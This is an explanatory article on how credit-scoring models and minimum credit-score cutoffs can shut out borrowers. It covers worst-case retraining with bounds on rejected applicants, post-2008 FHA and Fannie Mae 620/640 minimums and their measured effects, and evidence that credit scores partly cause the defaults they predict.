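Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data. The lender knows their features and, with one further assumption, can put limits on their chance of repaying. The assumption is that similar people repay at similar rates. Write α(*x*) for the true repayment probability of someone with features *x*, and *L* for the most that this probability can change per unit of distance between two applicants' features. Then for a rejected applicant *x*,

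lower limit = the largest value of α(*x*′) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′), or 0 if that is negative;

upper limit = the smallest value of α(*x*′) + *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′), or 1 if that is greater than 1,

where *x*′ ranges over everyone the lender has approved in any round so far.

Suppose the minimum credit score is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, borrowers who score exactly 60 repay 70 percent of the time, and *L* is 0.02 per point. An applicant who scores 55 must then have a repayment probability between 0.60 and 0.80. At a score of 40, the limits are 0.30 and 1, a range too wide to be much help. But if the lender once had a lower minimum, and its records show that people who scored 45 repaid half the time, the limits at 40 narrow to 0.40 and 0.60. Records of loans made before a strict period are therefore useful, provided the lender has kept them and people with a given profile still repay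 at the same rate.

The lender then trains its model on the actual outcomes of approved borrowers and on the worst case for everyone else. The worst case is the one that makes the model least accurate, not the one that is least profitable for the lender. If the model rates a rejected applicant at 0.10, the worst case is that the applicant's true probability is at the upper limit, and if it rates the applicant at 0.90, the worst case is the lower limit. This training discourages confident guesses about people whose outcomes the lender hasn't seen.

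The exact loss for a rejected applicant is

ℓ₀ + log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)),

where *l* and *u* are the two limits, ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant defaults, and Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus ℓ₀. This is a smoothed version of taking the larger of the two cases. For a single applicant considered alone, limits of 0 and 1 pull the rating to 0.5, and limits of 0.30 and 1 pull it to about 0.60.

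Valdrighi and colleagues do not try the remedy on their two-type example, but the result is easy to calculate. If the lender knows nothing about the rejected type's repayment probability and uses limits of 0 and 1, it chooses θ ≈ 0.105 instead of *B*. This is very close to the right answer of 0, but the rejected type still gets a rating of 0.47 and no loans. If the lender can set the lower limit at 0.12 or more, the method returns θ = 0 and everyone is approved. In this example, any *L* up to about 0.44 gives a lower limit that high.

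#### The guarantee

For logistic regression, the distance in one round between the worst-case model and the model fitted with full outcomes is at most

(*R*/γ) × the average of (*u* − *l*) over all applicants, counting approved applicants as 0,

where *R* is the largest size of any applicant's feature vector. The error is therefore small if the lender rejects few people or has narrow limits for those it does reject. Over many rounds the errors can build up, but not indefinitely. If κ is the largest possible one-round gap and the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, the distance from the stable model eventually falls to κ/(1 − εβ/γ) or less. With a ratio of 0.5, that is twice the one-round gap.

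This proves only that worst-case retraining stays near the stable model, not that it settles on a single model. It also assumes that the lender knows the repayment rates of approved applicants without sampling error, and that a small change in the model changes the population only a little. A cutoff can violate the second assumption because the treatment of applicants changes abruptly there.

### The lending simulation

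Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds. The applicants were 12 percent Black and 88 percent white, with credit scores and repayment rates drawn from FICO data in a Federal Reserve report. The lender used logistic regression with a cutoff of 0.5, plus a penalty for differences between the two groups' average scores. After each round, applicants' credit scores rose or fell in response to the lender's model, as in an earlier lending model by Liu and co-authors.

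For its stable model, the study used the last model of a lender that saw every outcome. It compared five methods that had no access to the outcomes of rejected applicants.

| Method | What the lender fits its model to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved only | Borrowers approved in the latest round | Farther from the stable model than worst-case training |
| Affine risk minimisation | Borrowers approved in the last three rounds | Almost identical to approved only |
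| Doubly robust estimator | Approved borrowers, weighted by their chance of approval, plus estimates for the rest | Diverged |
| Method of Chang and Wiens | Approved borrowers, plus the model's own predictions for the rest | Farther from the stable model than worst-case training |
| Worst-case training | Approved borrowers, plus limits for the rest | Closest to the stable model, at a distance of 0.212 |

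The second method, fitting to several recent rounds together, made almost no difference here, although a lender might hope that keeping more data would solve the problem. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), the source of the method, proves that with full outcomes, fitting to the last two to five rounds can match or improve on fitting to the latest round alone. But if the lender rejects much the same people in each of three rounds, pooling them triples its records of the people it approves and adds little about the people it rejects. The experiment does not cover a lender that still has records of loans from a more lenient period, which could contain the missing evidence.

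Worst-case training also uses earlier rounds, but it does so to narrow the gap between the upper and lower limits for rejected applicants. The average gap soon fell to about 0.1 and finished at about 0.08. The doubly robust estimator, by contrast, requires every applicant to have some chance of approval, and a fixed cutoff gives many applicants no chance.

A distance of 0.212 is hard to interpret on its own because it combines the differences in three coefficients, for credit score, race and the intercept. If the whole difference were in the intercept, an applicant whom the stable model rated at 0.50 would get 0.55. The same difference in the coefficient on credit score could change the rating far more, because the model multiplies that coefficient by the score. Valdrighi and colleagues report that the lender's average error nearly matched that of the lender with full outcomes, but they don't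 report how many applicants the two would have treated differently. In runs where credit scores reacted more strongly to the model, Chang and Wiens's method also matched the full-outcome lender's performance, even though it was farther from the stable model. Distance is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a lender predicts.

The good result probably does not follow from the guarantee, because the ratio εβ/γ is very likely above 1. The simulation's penalty on coefficients ensures a convexity γ of only about 0.02, and a change of model can move credit scores by several points.

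The simulation also doesn't directly test persistent exclusion. By the end, the average limits for rejected applicants were about 0.16 and 0.24, so most of them would have defaulted and the lender was right to reject them. It is still unknown whether the method would readmit a small group of reliable borrowers after a strict period.

### The number the lender cannot know

The limits depend on *L*, and in the main experiment Valdrighi and colleagues gave the lender the correct value, 0.15. A real lender with a fixed cutoff could not work out *L* from approved borrowers. Two populations could have the same repayment rates above the cutoff, while people just below it repay 45 percent of the time in one and 10 percent in the other. The lender's records would be the same for both, although the second population has a much larger *L*.

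One way around this is to approve a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. Valdrighi and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the outcomes of such a sample. A logistic curve is never steeper than a quarter of the size of its coefficients, so they used the fitted coefficients to estimate *L*, then added a margin for sampling error. With 200 random approvals, the estimate averaged 0.457, three times the true value. It fell to 0.287 with 2,000 approvals and 0.207 with 10,000. They describe the result as a heuristic because repayment in the simulation did not follow a logistic curve.

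| Value of *L* given to the lender | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|
| 0.075 (half the true value) | 0.159 |
| 0.1125 | 0.187 |
| 0.15 (the true value) | 0.212 |
| 0.1875 | 0.241 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 |
| 0.287 (estimated from 2,000 random approvals) | 0.363 |

An overestimate of *L* is safe but makes the limits wider and the model less precise. Even with *L* set to 0.287, the lender's model stayed closer to the stable model than those produced by competing methods, and its average error rose by only 0.001.

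The lender did best with values of *L* that were too small. These gave narrower limits, which still seem to have contained the true repayment probability for most applicants. A lender could not count on this, because the guarantee no longer holds once the true probability falls outside the limits, and the lender could not detect this from the records of approved borrowers.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that when the features are few and easy to understand, experts could supply a cautious upper bound for *L* instead. The experts would be judging how quickly repayment changes among people the lender may never have lent to.

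## Minimum credit scores for US mortgages after 2008

In US mortgage lending, two well-documented cutoffs rose in a crisis and stayed up for years. In early 2009, large lenders began to require a FICO credit score of at least 620, on a scale of 300 to 850, for federally insured loans, and in 2010 some of them raised the minimum to 640. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, applied its own minimum of 620 from December 2009 until November 2025.

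Neither case shows a retrained model continuing to reject a group after a strict rule had ended, as happened in the simulations. The lenders' minimums were still in force when researchers finished measuring their effects, and Fannie Mae dropped its minimum too recently for the results to be clear. The cases are better evidence of how much lending a standing cutoff prevents and how old a lender's records of the excluded borrowers can become.

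### FHA lenders adopt 620 and then 640

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages against default, which makes lenders more willing to accept borrowers with low credit scores. *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2017) describes how the FHA became the last resort for these borrowers. In the early 2000s, subprime lenders took much of the FHA's business by offering similar loans at lower prices, but most of those lenders had disappeared by 2008.

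As house prices fell, more FHA borrowers missed payments, and by the end of 2008, 6.8 percent of FHA loans were at least 90 days late. The government guaranteed payments to the owners of these loans, but lenders still paid the extra cost of servicing delinquent borrowers and worried about their reputations. In early 2009, two of the largest lenders, Wells Fargo and Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, announced they would require a credit score of at least 620 on new loans guaranteed by the FHA or the Department of Veterans Affairs. The average score on FHA loans rose from 663 in February to 692 in August.

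The move to 640 followed a change in supervision. In January 2010 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which oversees the FHA, introduced its own minimum scores of 500 for any FHA loan and 580 for borrowers with a down payment below 10 percent. These had little effect, because lenders were already making very few loans at such low scores. But HUD also announced it would review every lender's default rate and expel lenders whose rate was too high. It would now count loans a lender had bought from smaller firms as well as those it had made.

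Wells Fargo and Bank of America then stopped buying FHA loans to borrowers with credit scores below 640, though both kept lending to such borrowers directly. Other lenders reportedly set minimums as high as 660.

The FHA was therefore willing to insure many people whom lenders turned away. A lender might have refused a loan to a borrower with a score of 630 even if it expected the borrower to repay, because a few extra defaults could put its whole FHA business at risk. The 640 minimum is a clear example of a standing rule, the simplest of the three causes of lasting exclusion, because it did not depend on a model having lost its evidence.

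### Measuring the effect of a cutoff

It is hard to tell how many loans a cutoff prevents, because people with low scores also wanted fewer mortgages after the crisis. Many had lost work or were afraid to buy while prices were falling.

Laufer and Paciorek's solution relies on the abrupt change in lending that a cutoff causes at a particular score. People who score 619 probably want mortgages about as much as people who score 620. If lenders make far fewer loans to people who score 619, the difference must come mostly from the lenders.

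In 2005 lenders made about 70 loans to borrowers scoring 615 to 619 for every 100 loans to borrowers scoring 620 to 624. By 2010 they made only 20. The same comparison around 640 gave about 90 loans per 100 in 2005 and 45 in 2012. (The figure at 620 rose back to 40 by 2012, but only because lenders had by then cut their lending to people just above 620 too.)

Borrowers with scores below the cutoffs who still got loans were slightly safer in other respects. Their debts were a little lower relative to their incomes, and their loans were a little smaller relative to the value of their homes. Some lenders may have approved people with a score of 615 only if they had other strengths. If so, these borrowers' repayment records would be a less reliable guide to how others with that score would repay.

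#### A score for access to credit

Laufer and Paciorek then combined the two cutoffs into a measure of each person's access to mortgage credit. Write *r*₆₂₀ and *r*₆₄₀ for the ratios just described, such as 0.20 or 0.45. Under some simplifying assumptions, *r*₆₄₀ is the share of lenders willing to go below 640, and *r*₆₂₀ is the share of those lenders who are also willing to go below 620. Someone who approaches a lender at random then has this chance of clearing its minimum:

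P(score of 640 or more) + P(620 to 639) × *r*₆₄₀ + P(below 620) × *r*₆₄₀ × *r*₆₂₀.

The formula uses probabilities because the main data set lacks FICO scores. It is a panel of credit records that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtains from the credit bureau Equifax, and it has Equifax's own score instead. Laufer and Paciorek used a second data set with both scores to estimate how likely a person with a given Equifax score was to fall on either side of each cutoff.

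Take someone with a 30 percent chance of a FICO score of 640 or more, a 20 percent chance of a score from 620 to 639, and a 50 percent chance of a lower one. With the ratios of 2005, this person's access to credit is

0.30 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80.

With the 2012 ratios, access is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.48. Someone certain to score above 640 has access of 1 in both years.

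#### Comparing borrowers over time

The method, a form of difference-in-differences, compares changes in borrowing between people the new minimums affected more and people they affected less. A simple version would be misleading if demand fell more among people with low scores. Laufer and Paciorek therefore allow for a different linear relationship between score and borrowing in each quarter. They base their estimate on the remaining drops in borrowing that occurred when lenders introduced the cutoffs and that fit the curved pattern cutoffs at 620 and 640 would produce.

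They applied this to a random 2.5 percent of Americans with credit files, keeping only those with Equifax scores between 530 and 730. The sample covers 2008 to 2011, and they followed each person's borrowing for another four years.

### Fewer mortgages, with no catching up

Moving from no access (0) to full access (1) raised a person's chance of taking out a mortgage in the same quarter by 1 percentage point. Nobody in the data experienced a change that large. For people near the bottom of the score range, access fell from about 0.7 in 2008 to 0.2 in 2011, so the cutoffs lowered their quarterly chance of taking out a mortgage by about 0.5 percentage points. The average chance across the whole sample was just under 1 percent.

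The longer-term results help to show whether people had merely postponed a mortgage.

| Period | Effect of full access on the chance of a new mortgage | Average chance in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 1 percentage point | 0.9% |
| Four quarters | about 3 percentage points | 3.5% |
| Sixteen quarters | about 3 percentage points | 13% |

The gap in borrowing between people without access and the others widened at first and then stayed at about 3 points. It would have closed if those without access had waited a year and then borrowed. The published version of *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (2022) reports that falling below the minimums has very large negative effects on borrowing for up to two years, and that these effects do not reverse within four. The earlier working paper had described the effects as weakening over time, which is true relative to the rising average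 but could suggest that people caught up.

This persisted because the minimums stayed in place and most people's scores changed too slowly to clear them. In their *Online Appendix* (2020), Laufer and Paciorek report that people who began with an Equifax score of about 530 gained roughly 40 points in four years, but their access to credit was still only about 0.4. People who began above 620 moved by less than 10 points on average. A lender could have produced this pattern with a fixed rule and no model.

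The exclusion may also have harmed some people's credit records. According to the published version, access to new mortgage credit reduced delinquency on other debts, so keeping a minimum score in place can lead to more damaged records.

#### How firm the estimate is

The size of the effect depends somewhat on who is in the sample. When Laufer and Paciorek kept only people with scores from 580 to 680, the effect in the first quarter fell from 1 percentage point to 0.4, with a standard error of 0.3, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. They argue that this version discards too much information, because the curved pattern looks almost like a straight line over a short range of scores, and the controls absorb it.

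Their explanation is plausible. When they kept the same narrow range but held the effect of the score constant across quarters, the estimate was 1.3 points. The abrupt drop in loans at 620 and 640 is also hard to explain without stricter lenders. It is fairly safe to conclude that the minimums prevented many mortgages, but how many is less certain.

#### The total

The minimums had a small effect on the market as a whole. Laufer and Paciorek estimate in the working paper that they prevented about 580,000 mortgages from 2011 to 2014. Lenders made 31 million mortgages in those years, and would have made about 2 percent more without the minimums. They would have made about 7 percent more to people with scores between 530 and 730.

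In 2011 alone, an estimated 260,000 mortgages were missing, or about 3.5 percent of the market and 16 percent of lending within that range of scores. All these figures cover only the direct effect of the two minimums, not other ways lenders became stricter.

A cutoff can therefore matter a great deal to the people near it but have little effect on a lender's total volume. The same was true of the simulated lender, whose overall approval rate barely changed after it raised its cutoff once.

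### Who lost access

Groups with the lowest scores sometimes lost fewer mortgages than groups with higher scores. Laufer and Paciorek grouped people by the share of Black residents in their neighbourhood. Access to credit fell furthest where that share was above half, but a given loss of access had only about half as much effect on borrowing there, presumably because fewer residents were looking to buy. The overall effect was largest in neighbourhoods where 10 to 50 percent of residents were Black.

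Income followed the same pattern. People in the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods lost the most access, but the net effect on borrowing was greater in the middle half. The number of mortgages fell most among younger and middle-aged adults, who were more likely than older people to have low scores and more likely than the very young to want a house.

In an August 2026 brief, The Pew Charitable Trusts describe a much longer decline. Lenders made 1.08 million home-purchase loans to people with scores of 601 to 660 in 2000 and 293,000 in 2024, a fall of 73 percent.

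Stricter standards explain only part of this decline. The group's loan count was 22.3 percent of all home-purchase loans in 2000 and 9.5 percent in 2024, which implies that the whole market shrank from about 4.8 million loans to 3.1 million. If the group had kept its share, it would have received about 690,000 loans in 2024. Roughly half of the decline therefore comes from the smaller market, and the rest from the group's smaller share of it.

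Pew considers whether the mortgage share of people with credit scores of 600 to 699 fell because Americans' scores improved. Between 2005 and 2024, this group's share of new mortgages, including refinancing, fell from 35.6 to 22.3 percent, while its share of adults fell only from 24.5 to 22.2 percent, so better scores can't account for most of the change. But 2005 was near the height of the housing boom, when the group's share of loans was far larger than its share of adults. By 2024 the two shares were almost equal.

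The figures also reflect much more than the effect of the minimums at 620 and 640. Most scores between 601 and 660 are above 620, and Pew lists several other reasons lenders might avoid such borrowers, including higher fees, capital rules and the risk of having to buy back a bad loan.

Some groups are much more likely than others to have scores in this range. Among people who took out mortgages between 2013 and 2023, about 19.5 percent had scores of 600 to 699.

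| Borrowers | Share with scores of 600 to 699 |
|---|---|
| Black | 37.5% |
| Under 25 | 33.5% |
| Hispanic | 26.9% |
| First-time buyers | 26.8% |
| Small mortgages | 26.0% |
| Rural | 25.3% |
| All borrowers | 19.5% |

These percentages describe people who got a mortgage, so they probably understate the differences among people who wanted one. In a separate survey of applicants from 2013 to 2025, lenders turned down 65 percent of those with scores below 620 and 38 percent of those with scores from 620 to 679, compared with 14 percent overall. The survey is small, and refused applicants may have had weaknesses besides their scores.

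### What tighter standards did for defaults

Borrowers with low scores default more often. Of the loans that Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac bought between 1999 and 2024, 6.5 percent of those to borrowers scoring 619 or lower ended in default, compared with 0.4 percent of those to borrowers scoring 760 to 779. A lender that stops accepting the lower-scoring group will have fewer defaults, but it will also turn away many people who would have repaid.

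Pew cites research for the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, on what share of each year's new mortgages would default in a crisis like that of 2008. The estimate was 18.4 percent for 1997 and 13.5 percent for 2019, and a later update put it at 10.4 percent by 2021. All the estimates assume an equally severe crisis, so the decline reflects changes in who was borrowing and on what terms.

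Actual defaults fell much further, and Pew attributes a large part of the decline to better treatment of people who had already missed payments. Mortgage servicers now have to consider alternatives before they begin a foreclosure, such as temporarily suspending payments or moving missed payments to the end of the loan. The record for borrowers with scores of 620 to 699 illustrates this.

| Year of loan | Ever 180 days late | Defaulted | Share of late borrowers who defaulted |
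|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 55% |
| 2005–2009 | 16.6% | 10.1% | 61% |
| 2010–2014 | 4.8% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 2015–2019 | 8.9% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 2020–2024 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 4% |

Borrowers who took out loans in 2020 to 2024 fell seriously behind almost as often as those who borrowed in 2000 to 2004, but far fewer defaulted. If 55 percent of those who fell seriously behind had still gone on to default, the default rate for the 2020 to 2024 group would be about 1.9 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Stricter screening of applicants can't easily explain this difference, because it arose after the borrowers were already in trouble.

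The comparison makes recent loans look somewhat safer than they are, because loans from 2020 to 2024 have had less time to default and rising house prices have let struggling owners sell and repay what they owe. A long fall in house prices would probably push defaults up again. Still, the default rate on loans from 2005 would be a poor guide to how a similar borrower would fare today, which matters for a lender whose only records of a group are old.

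### Software approvals below 620

Until August 2016, the FHA required a person to review any application with a credit score below 620 and monthly debt payments above 43 percent of income. After that, the FHA's software, TOTAL Scorecard, could approve these applications itself. It uses more than a hundred pieces of information about the applicant, the property and the loan.

*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) uses borrowers with higher scores, whom the rule had never affected, to estimate how lending below 620 would have changed without the new policy. Lenders made more loans above the 43 percent line and fewer just under it, which suggests that some borrowers had previously kept their loans small enough to avoid the manual review. The total number of loans to borrowers below 620 rose by 10.3 percent.

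The new loans did not perform noticeably worse than earlier loans with similar debt levels. The baseline default rate was 5.9 percent. Gao and colleagues found no sign that delinquency rose more for borrowers with scores below 620 than for others, even in places where unemployment had increased most. But the FHA's loans became riskier overall because more of them went to people with low scores and high debts. Gao and colleagues calculate that the FHA could cover this added risk by raising its insurance premium about 0.02 percentage points.

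One reason for the increase may be that the software used the recorded information better than people did. Another may be that lenders worried less about being blamed for a bad loan once the FHA's own software had approved it. In line with the second explanation, lending rose by 16.1 percent at banks, which tend to be more cautious about regulators, and by 11 percent at other lenders. Fear of HUD's reviews had also led lenders to raise their minimums in 2010.

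Some groups gained much less than others.

| Borrowers | Increase in loans |
|---|---|
| High-income | 12% |
| White | 10% |
| Low-income | 3% |
| Black | 1% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the software may have helped Black and low-income applicants less because historical data contain less information about people like them. That would be a form of the missing-evidence problem. But when they modelled borrowers' demand and lenders' approval rules separately, differences in approval explained only about a third of the gap between racial groups. Most of the gap came from differences in demand, for instance because some people lacked savings or did not know about the change.

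The FHA had continued to insure loans to people with credit scores below 620, including some with high debts whom human reviewers had approved. It therefore had recent repayment records for borrowers like those its software began to approve, and other lenders may lack such records. The good results show that software can work below 620 when these records exist, but they are weaker evidence about software whose owner stopped buying such loans years earlier.

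### Fannie Mae's minimum

Fannie Mae's rules matter to lenders because many want to sell it their loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought a third of home-purchase mortgages made between 2018 and 2024, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. Lenders often assess loans with the two companies' software even when they sell the loans to another buyer.

For almost sixteen years, a loan had to pass two separate tests to get approval from Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's underwriting software. The borrower needed a credit score of at least 620, and the software had to find the overall risk acceptable. Fannie Mae's *Another Step to Unlock Homeownership for Underserved Borrowers* explains that credit scores are not an integral part of the risk assessment, because the software does its own analysis of the credit report. Someone with a score of 610 might therefore have passed the risk assessment and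 still been ineligible.

The 620 minimum was a rule added to a model, so changing it would not directly alter the model's estimates. But the minimum determined which loans Fannie Mae bought, and therefore which outcomes the company could later use to improve the software.

#### Testing the rule with loans from before it

The effect on Fannie Mae's evidence became visible in 2021, when the company changed how it applied the minimum to couples. It took the middle of each borrower's three credit bureau scores, and had previously required the lower of the couple's two middle scores to be at least 620. The new rule required only that the two middle scores average at least 620. A couple with middle scores of 600 and 700 had been ineligible, but their average of 650 now met the minimum.

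Before making the change, Fannie Mae wanted to know how such couples repaid their loans. It could not learn this from loans made under the old rule, which had excluded them, so it used loans it had bought between 2000 and 2010. It says it chose this period because there was no 620 minimum before December 2009.

The older records contained 483,302 loans made to pairs of borrowers in which at least one person scored below 620. Fannie Mae compared how often these loans became at least 90 days late, using an index that set the rate for pairs with an average score below 620 at 100.

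| Couple's average score | Loans | Relative rate of serious delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 237,988 | 100 |
| 620–639 | 133,154 | 85 |
| 640–659 | 62,903 | 64 |
| 660–679 | 30,865 | 46 |
| 680 or more | 18,392 | 37 |

Just over half of the loans had an average of 620 or more, and the old rule would have excluded all of them. Yet the couples with the highest averages fell seriously behind only about a third as often as those with averages below 620. Fannie Mae could discover this because it had once bought such loans and kept the records. If the minimum had always been in place, or if the company had discarded the records after ten years, it would have had little or no evidence of its own to question the rule.

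Most borrowers below the minimum score never fell seriously behind on their payments, even though the period included the worst housing crash in decades. Among loans with an average score under 620, 19 percent became at least 90 days late at some point.

However, the records cover only borrowers whom lenders and Fannie Mae had accepted at the time. Some of those with low scores probably had compensating strengths, such as large savings, that other people with the same scores lacked. The evidence about borrowers with scores below 620 was therefore selective even before the minimum existed.

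Two exceptions have also produced a few newer loans. The 2021 change let in couples with one low score, and in April 2022 Fannie Mae removed the minimum for RefiNow, a refinancing option (Fannie Mae, 2022). The company can learn little from either about a first-time buyer who applies alone with a score of 600.

### The end of the minimum

Fannie Mae announced in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) that the 620 minimum credit score would no longer apply to new applications from 16 November 2025. It replaced the score with a minimum standard based on Desktop Underwriter's assessment of the borrower's credit risk. Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score for loans* (2025) describes the new test as applying regardless of credit score. Freddie Mac had already dropped its minimum, according to The Daily Economy's *Fannie Mae Set to Scrap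 620 Credit Score Minimum*.

Removing the minimum score did not guarantee anyone a loan. Bill Pulte, the director of the FHFA, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", as reported in Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. If the software was already rejecting most applicants below 620 on other grounds, the change will affect few of them.

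#### The case for keeping it

Clifford Rossi, a University of Maryland professor, objected to the change in a December 2025 opinion piece for HousingWire. Rossi had worked at both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), and had helped develop Freddie Mac's first automated scorecard and its cutoffs. *Easing GSE credit score requirements raises risk concerns* argues that a minimum score protects against errors in the software. According to Rossi, a model can separate good loans from bad ones only if its historical data contain enough of both. The data include too few loans to borrowers with scores below 620, so the model's estimates for them are unreliable, and investors could lose money on loans that it wrongly approves.

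Researchers who study selective labels worry about the same lack of evidence, but they fear that a model without data will keep rejecting people who would repay, while Rossi fears that it will accept people who will not. Both errors are possible, but wrongful rejections are harder to correct because they leave no repayment records.

Keeping the minimum would also prolong the lack of data used to justify it. Rossi's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expand slowly, with limits on how many loans below the minimum Fannie Mae buys at first, than to keep the rule indefinitely.

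#### Are the old loans enough?

One reply to Rossi is that Fannie Mae does have data. Fannie Mae says it had no 620 minimum before December 2009, although Rossi writes that the two companies had kept minimum scores for decades. The 2021 study alone included nearly 238,000 loans to couples with an average score below 620, a count that excludes single borrowers. That is far more than the handful of loans in each of the small groups in the simulations.

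The age of the old loans is a more serious problem than their number. By November 2025, even the newest loans from before the minimum were about sixteen years old. Many of them went through a housing crash, when servicers gave struggling borrowers less help. Among borrowers just above the minimum, the share of seriously late loans that ended in default has since fallen from more than half to about one in twenty. If the software learned about people below 620 mainly from the old loans, it might greatly overstate how often they would default today.

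Fannie Mae could adjust for this using its continuous records for people with scores from 620 to 699. It could measure how much their repayment has improved and assume a similar improvement below 620. That assumption is reasonable just below 620 and more doubtful at 560. Valdrighi and colleagues' limits for rejected applicants rest on a similar assumption, that similar people repay at similar rates.

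Pew notes that the exact workings of the main underwriting systems are not public, so an outsider can't tell whether the old loans are still in Desktop Underwriter's training data, or how much weight they carry.

#### What has happened since

There is still little evidence on how many people with scores below 620 the software has approved since the minimum ended. Pew's brief, published nine months afterwards, gives no figures. The earliest of these loans are only about a year old, too recent to show much about long-term repayment.

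A low approval rate alone would not show that the software had lost evidence about these applicants, because many of them have high debts or recent missed payments and rejecting them may be correct. To find persistent exclusion, someone would have to identify a group that the software keeps rejecting and show that its members would have repaid often enough to qualify.

Fannie Mae could run some past FHA loans through Desktop Underwriter to see whether the software would have rejected many people who went on to repay. Gao and colleagues used a data set that covers nearly all FHA-insured loans and includes each borrower's credit score, debts and payment history. It contains loans to people with scores below 620 from years when Fannie Mae was buying hardly any such loans. FHA borrowers often make small down payments, so the results would not apply exactly to Fannie Mae's borrowers.

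## Credit scores that cause some of the defaults they predict

A low credit score can make a borrower more likely to default by raising their interest rate, as mentioned earlier. It may also lead a lender to refuse a loan that would have paid off a more expensive debt. If the borrower then misses payments, the low score looks accurate, even though it helped cause the missed payments.

This feedback changes whether some borrowers default, and it doesn't depend on missing data. Complete outcome data would have corrected the lender in the earlier example with two types of applicant, but it would not solve the problem here because the extra defaults really happen.

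### A natural experiment with credit inquiries

People with low scores default more often, but they also tend to have weaker finances, so simply comparing them with people who have high scores cannot show how the score itself affects default. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, isolate that effect by using a rule that gives similar people different scores.

Hard inquiries lower a person's score because several of them can mean the person is taking on a lot of debt. But people also get several inquiries when they compare offers for a single loan, and scoring companies try not to lower scores for this. VantageScore, a competitor of FICO, counts all inquiries within 14 days of each other as one, according to its *An Inquiry into Credit Inquiries*.

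Suppose two people each apply to two lenders. One person waits 14 days between applications and the other waits 15. Both credit reports list two inquiries, but the score counts one for the first person and two for the second.

Duarte and Fonseca compare people on either side of this limit using regression discontinuity. In this method, a researcher fits one line to the default rates of people just inside the limit and another to the rates of people just outside it, then measures the gap between the lines at the limit. The lines allow for gradual differences between people who apply quickly and people who wait. The method assumes that nothing else about borrowers changes abruptly at 14 days.

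Suppose the default rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each extra day between inquiries and reaches 20 percent at day 14. If the score had no effect, the rate at day 15 would be 20.1 percent. An actual rate of 23.3 percent would mean a jump of 3.2 percentage points.

Duarte and Fonseca found a jump in defaults among people with derogatories, which are serious blemishes on a credit report, such as unpaid debts in collection. One additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average, and the default rate in this group rose by 3.2 percentage points over the next two years. The default rate did not change among people with clean records.

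The effect is surprisingly large for such a small, brief change in the score. According to VantageScore, scores typically recover from an inquiry within 90 days if the person keeps paying bills on time. The timing may explain the effect, because these people are looking for credit while their scores are lower, and five points could put some of them below a lender's cutoff or into a more expensive price band. People with clean records probably have more lenders to choose from.

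Careful planning by some borrowers could also create a jump in defaults, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Experian's *Do Multiple Loan Inquiries Affect Your Credit Score?* suggests that readers submit their applications within 14 days. If organised people follow this advice, borrowers who apply just outside the limit might default more often whatever their scores. But people with clean records can plan their applications too, and they show no jump.

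Purnanandam and Wirth reached a similar conclusion by studying borrowers on an online lending marketplace, whose ratings changed after new rules in March 2020. The rating change affected defaults even though the borrowers' underlying records were the same, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*.

### How much of the link is self-fulfilling

Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between credit scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with earlier derogatory marks on their credit reports. By their estimate, the scores themselves cause at least that share of the difference in default rates between people with different scores in this group.

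Suppose people who score 600 default 10 percentage points more often than people who score 650. If lowering someone's score from 650 to 600, with no other change, would raise their chance of default by 1.3 points, then 13 percent of the difference is self-fulfilling. The other 8.7 points reflect differences in finances that the score measures.

The estimate cannot come from scaling up the effect of one inquiry. If a five-point drop in score raises the default rate by 3.2 percentage points, a 100-point drop would raise it by 64 at the same rate, which is more than the whole difference in default between most borrowers 100 points apart. The first few points may matter most because they determine whether a particular application succeeds. Duarte and Fonseca present the 13 percent share as a minimum.

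### Why a scorer can gain from these defaults

A company that sells credit scores may benefit from defaults that its scores cause. If its customers judge the scores by AUC or another measure of how well a score separates defaulters from repayers, the extra defaults improve the result.

Suppose 200 people each have a 20 percent chance of default, and a scorer gives half of them a lower score for no good reason. In one version of this example the score affects nobody, and in the other the low score causes ten more people to default.

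| | Defaults among 100 people with low scores | Defaults among 100 people with high scores | AUC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have no effect | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Low scores cause ten defaults | 30 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.185 |

The AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.57, although the scores contain no information about who was going to default. The forecasts become less accurate, even if they correctly predict the default rate in each half, because individual outcomes are harder to predict in a group where 30 percent default than in one where 20 percent do. The last column shows the average squared gap between the predicted default rate and each outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0.

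Duarte and Fonseca show that a scorer has an incentive to limit self-fulfilling defaults if it aims for accurate forecasts, but not if it aims to separate defaulters from repayers.

Accuracy is not a perfect safeguard either. If 60 percent of a group already default, raising the default rate to 70 percent makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Most groups of borrowers default far less often, but applicants whom lenders normally reject might default at rates this high.

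When Chien and colleagues' simulated lender shut out a group, its observed AUC rose but its true AUC fell. Here the true AUC rises as well, so a lender could test the score on every applicant and still not notice the problem.

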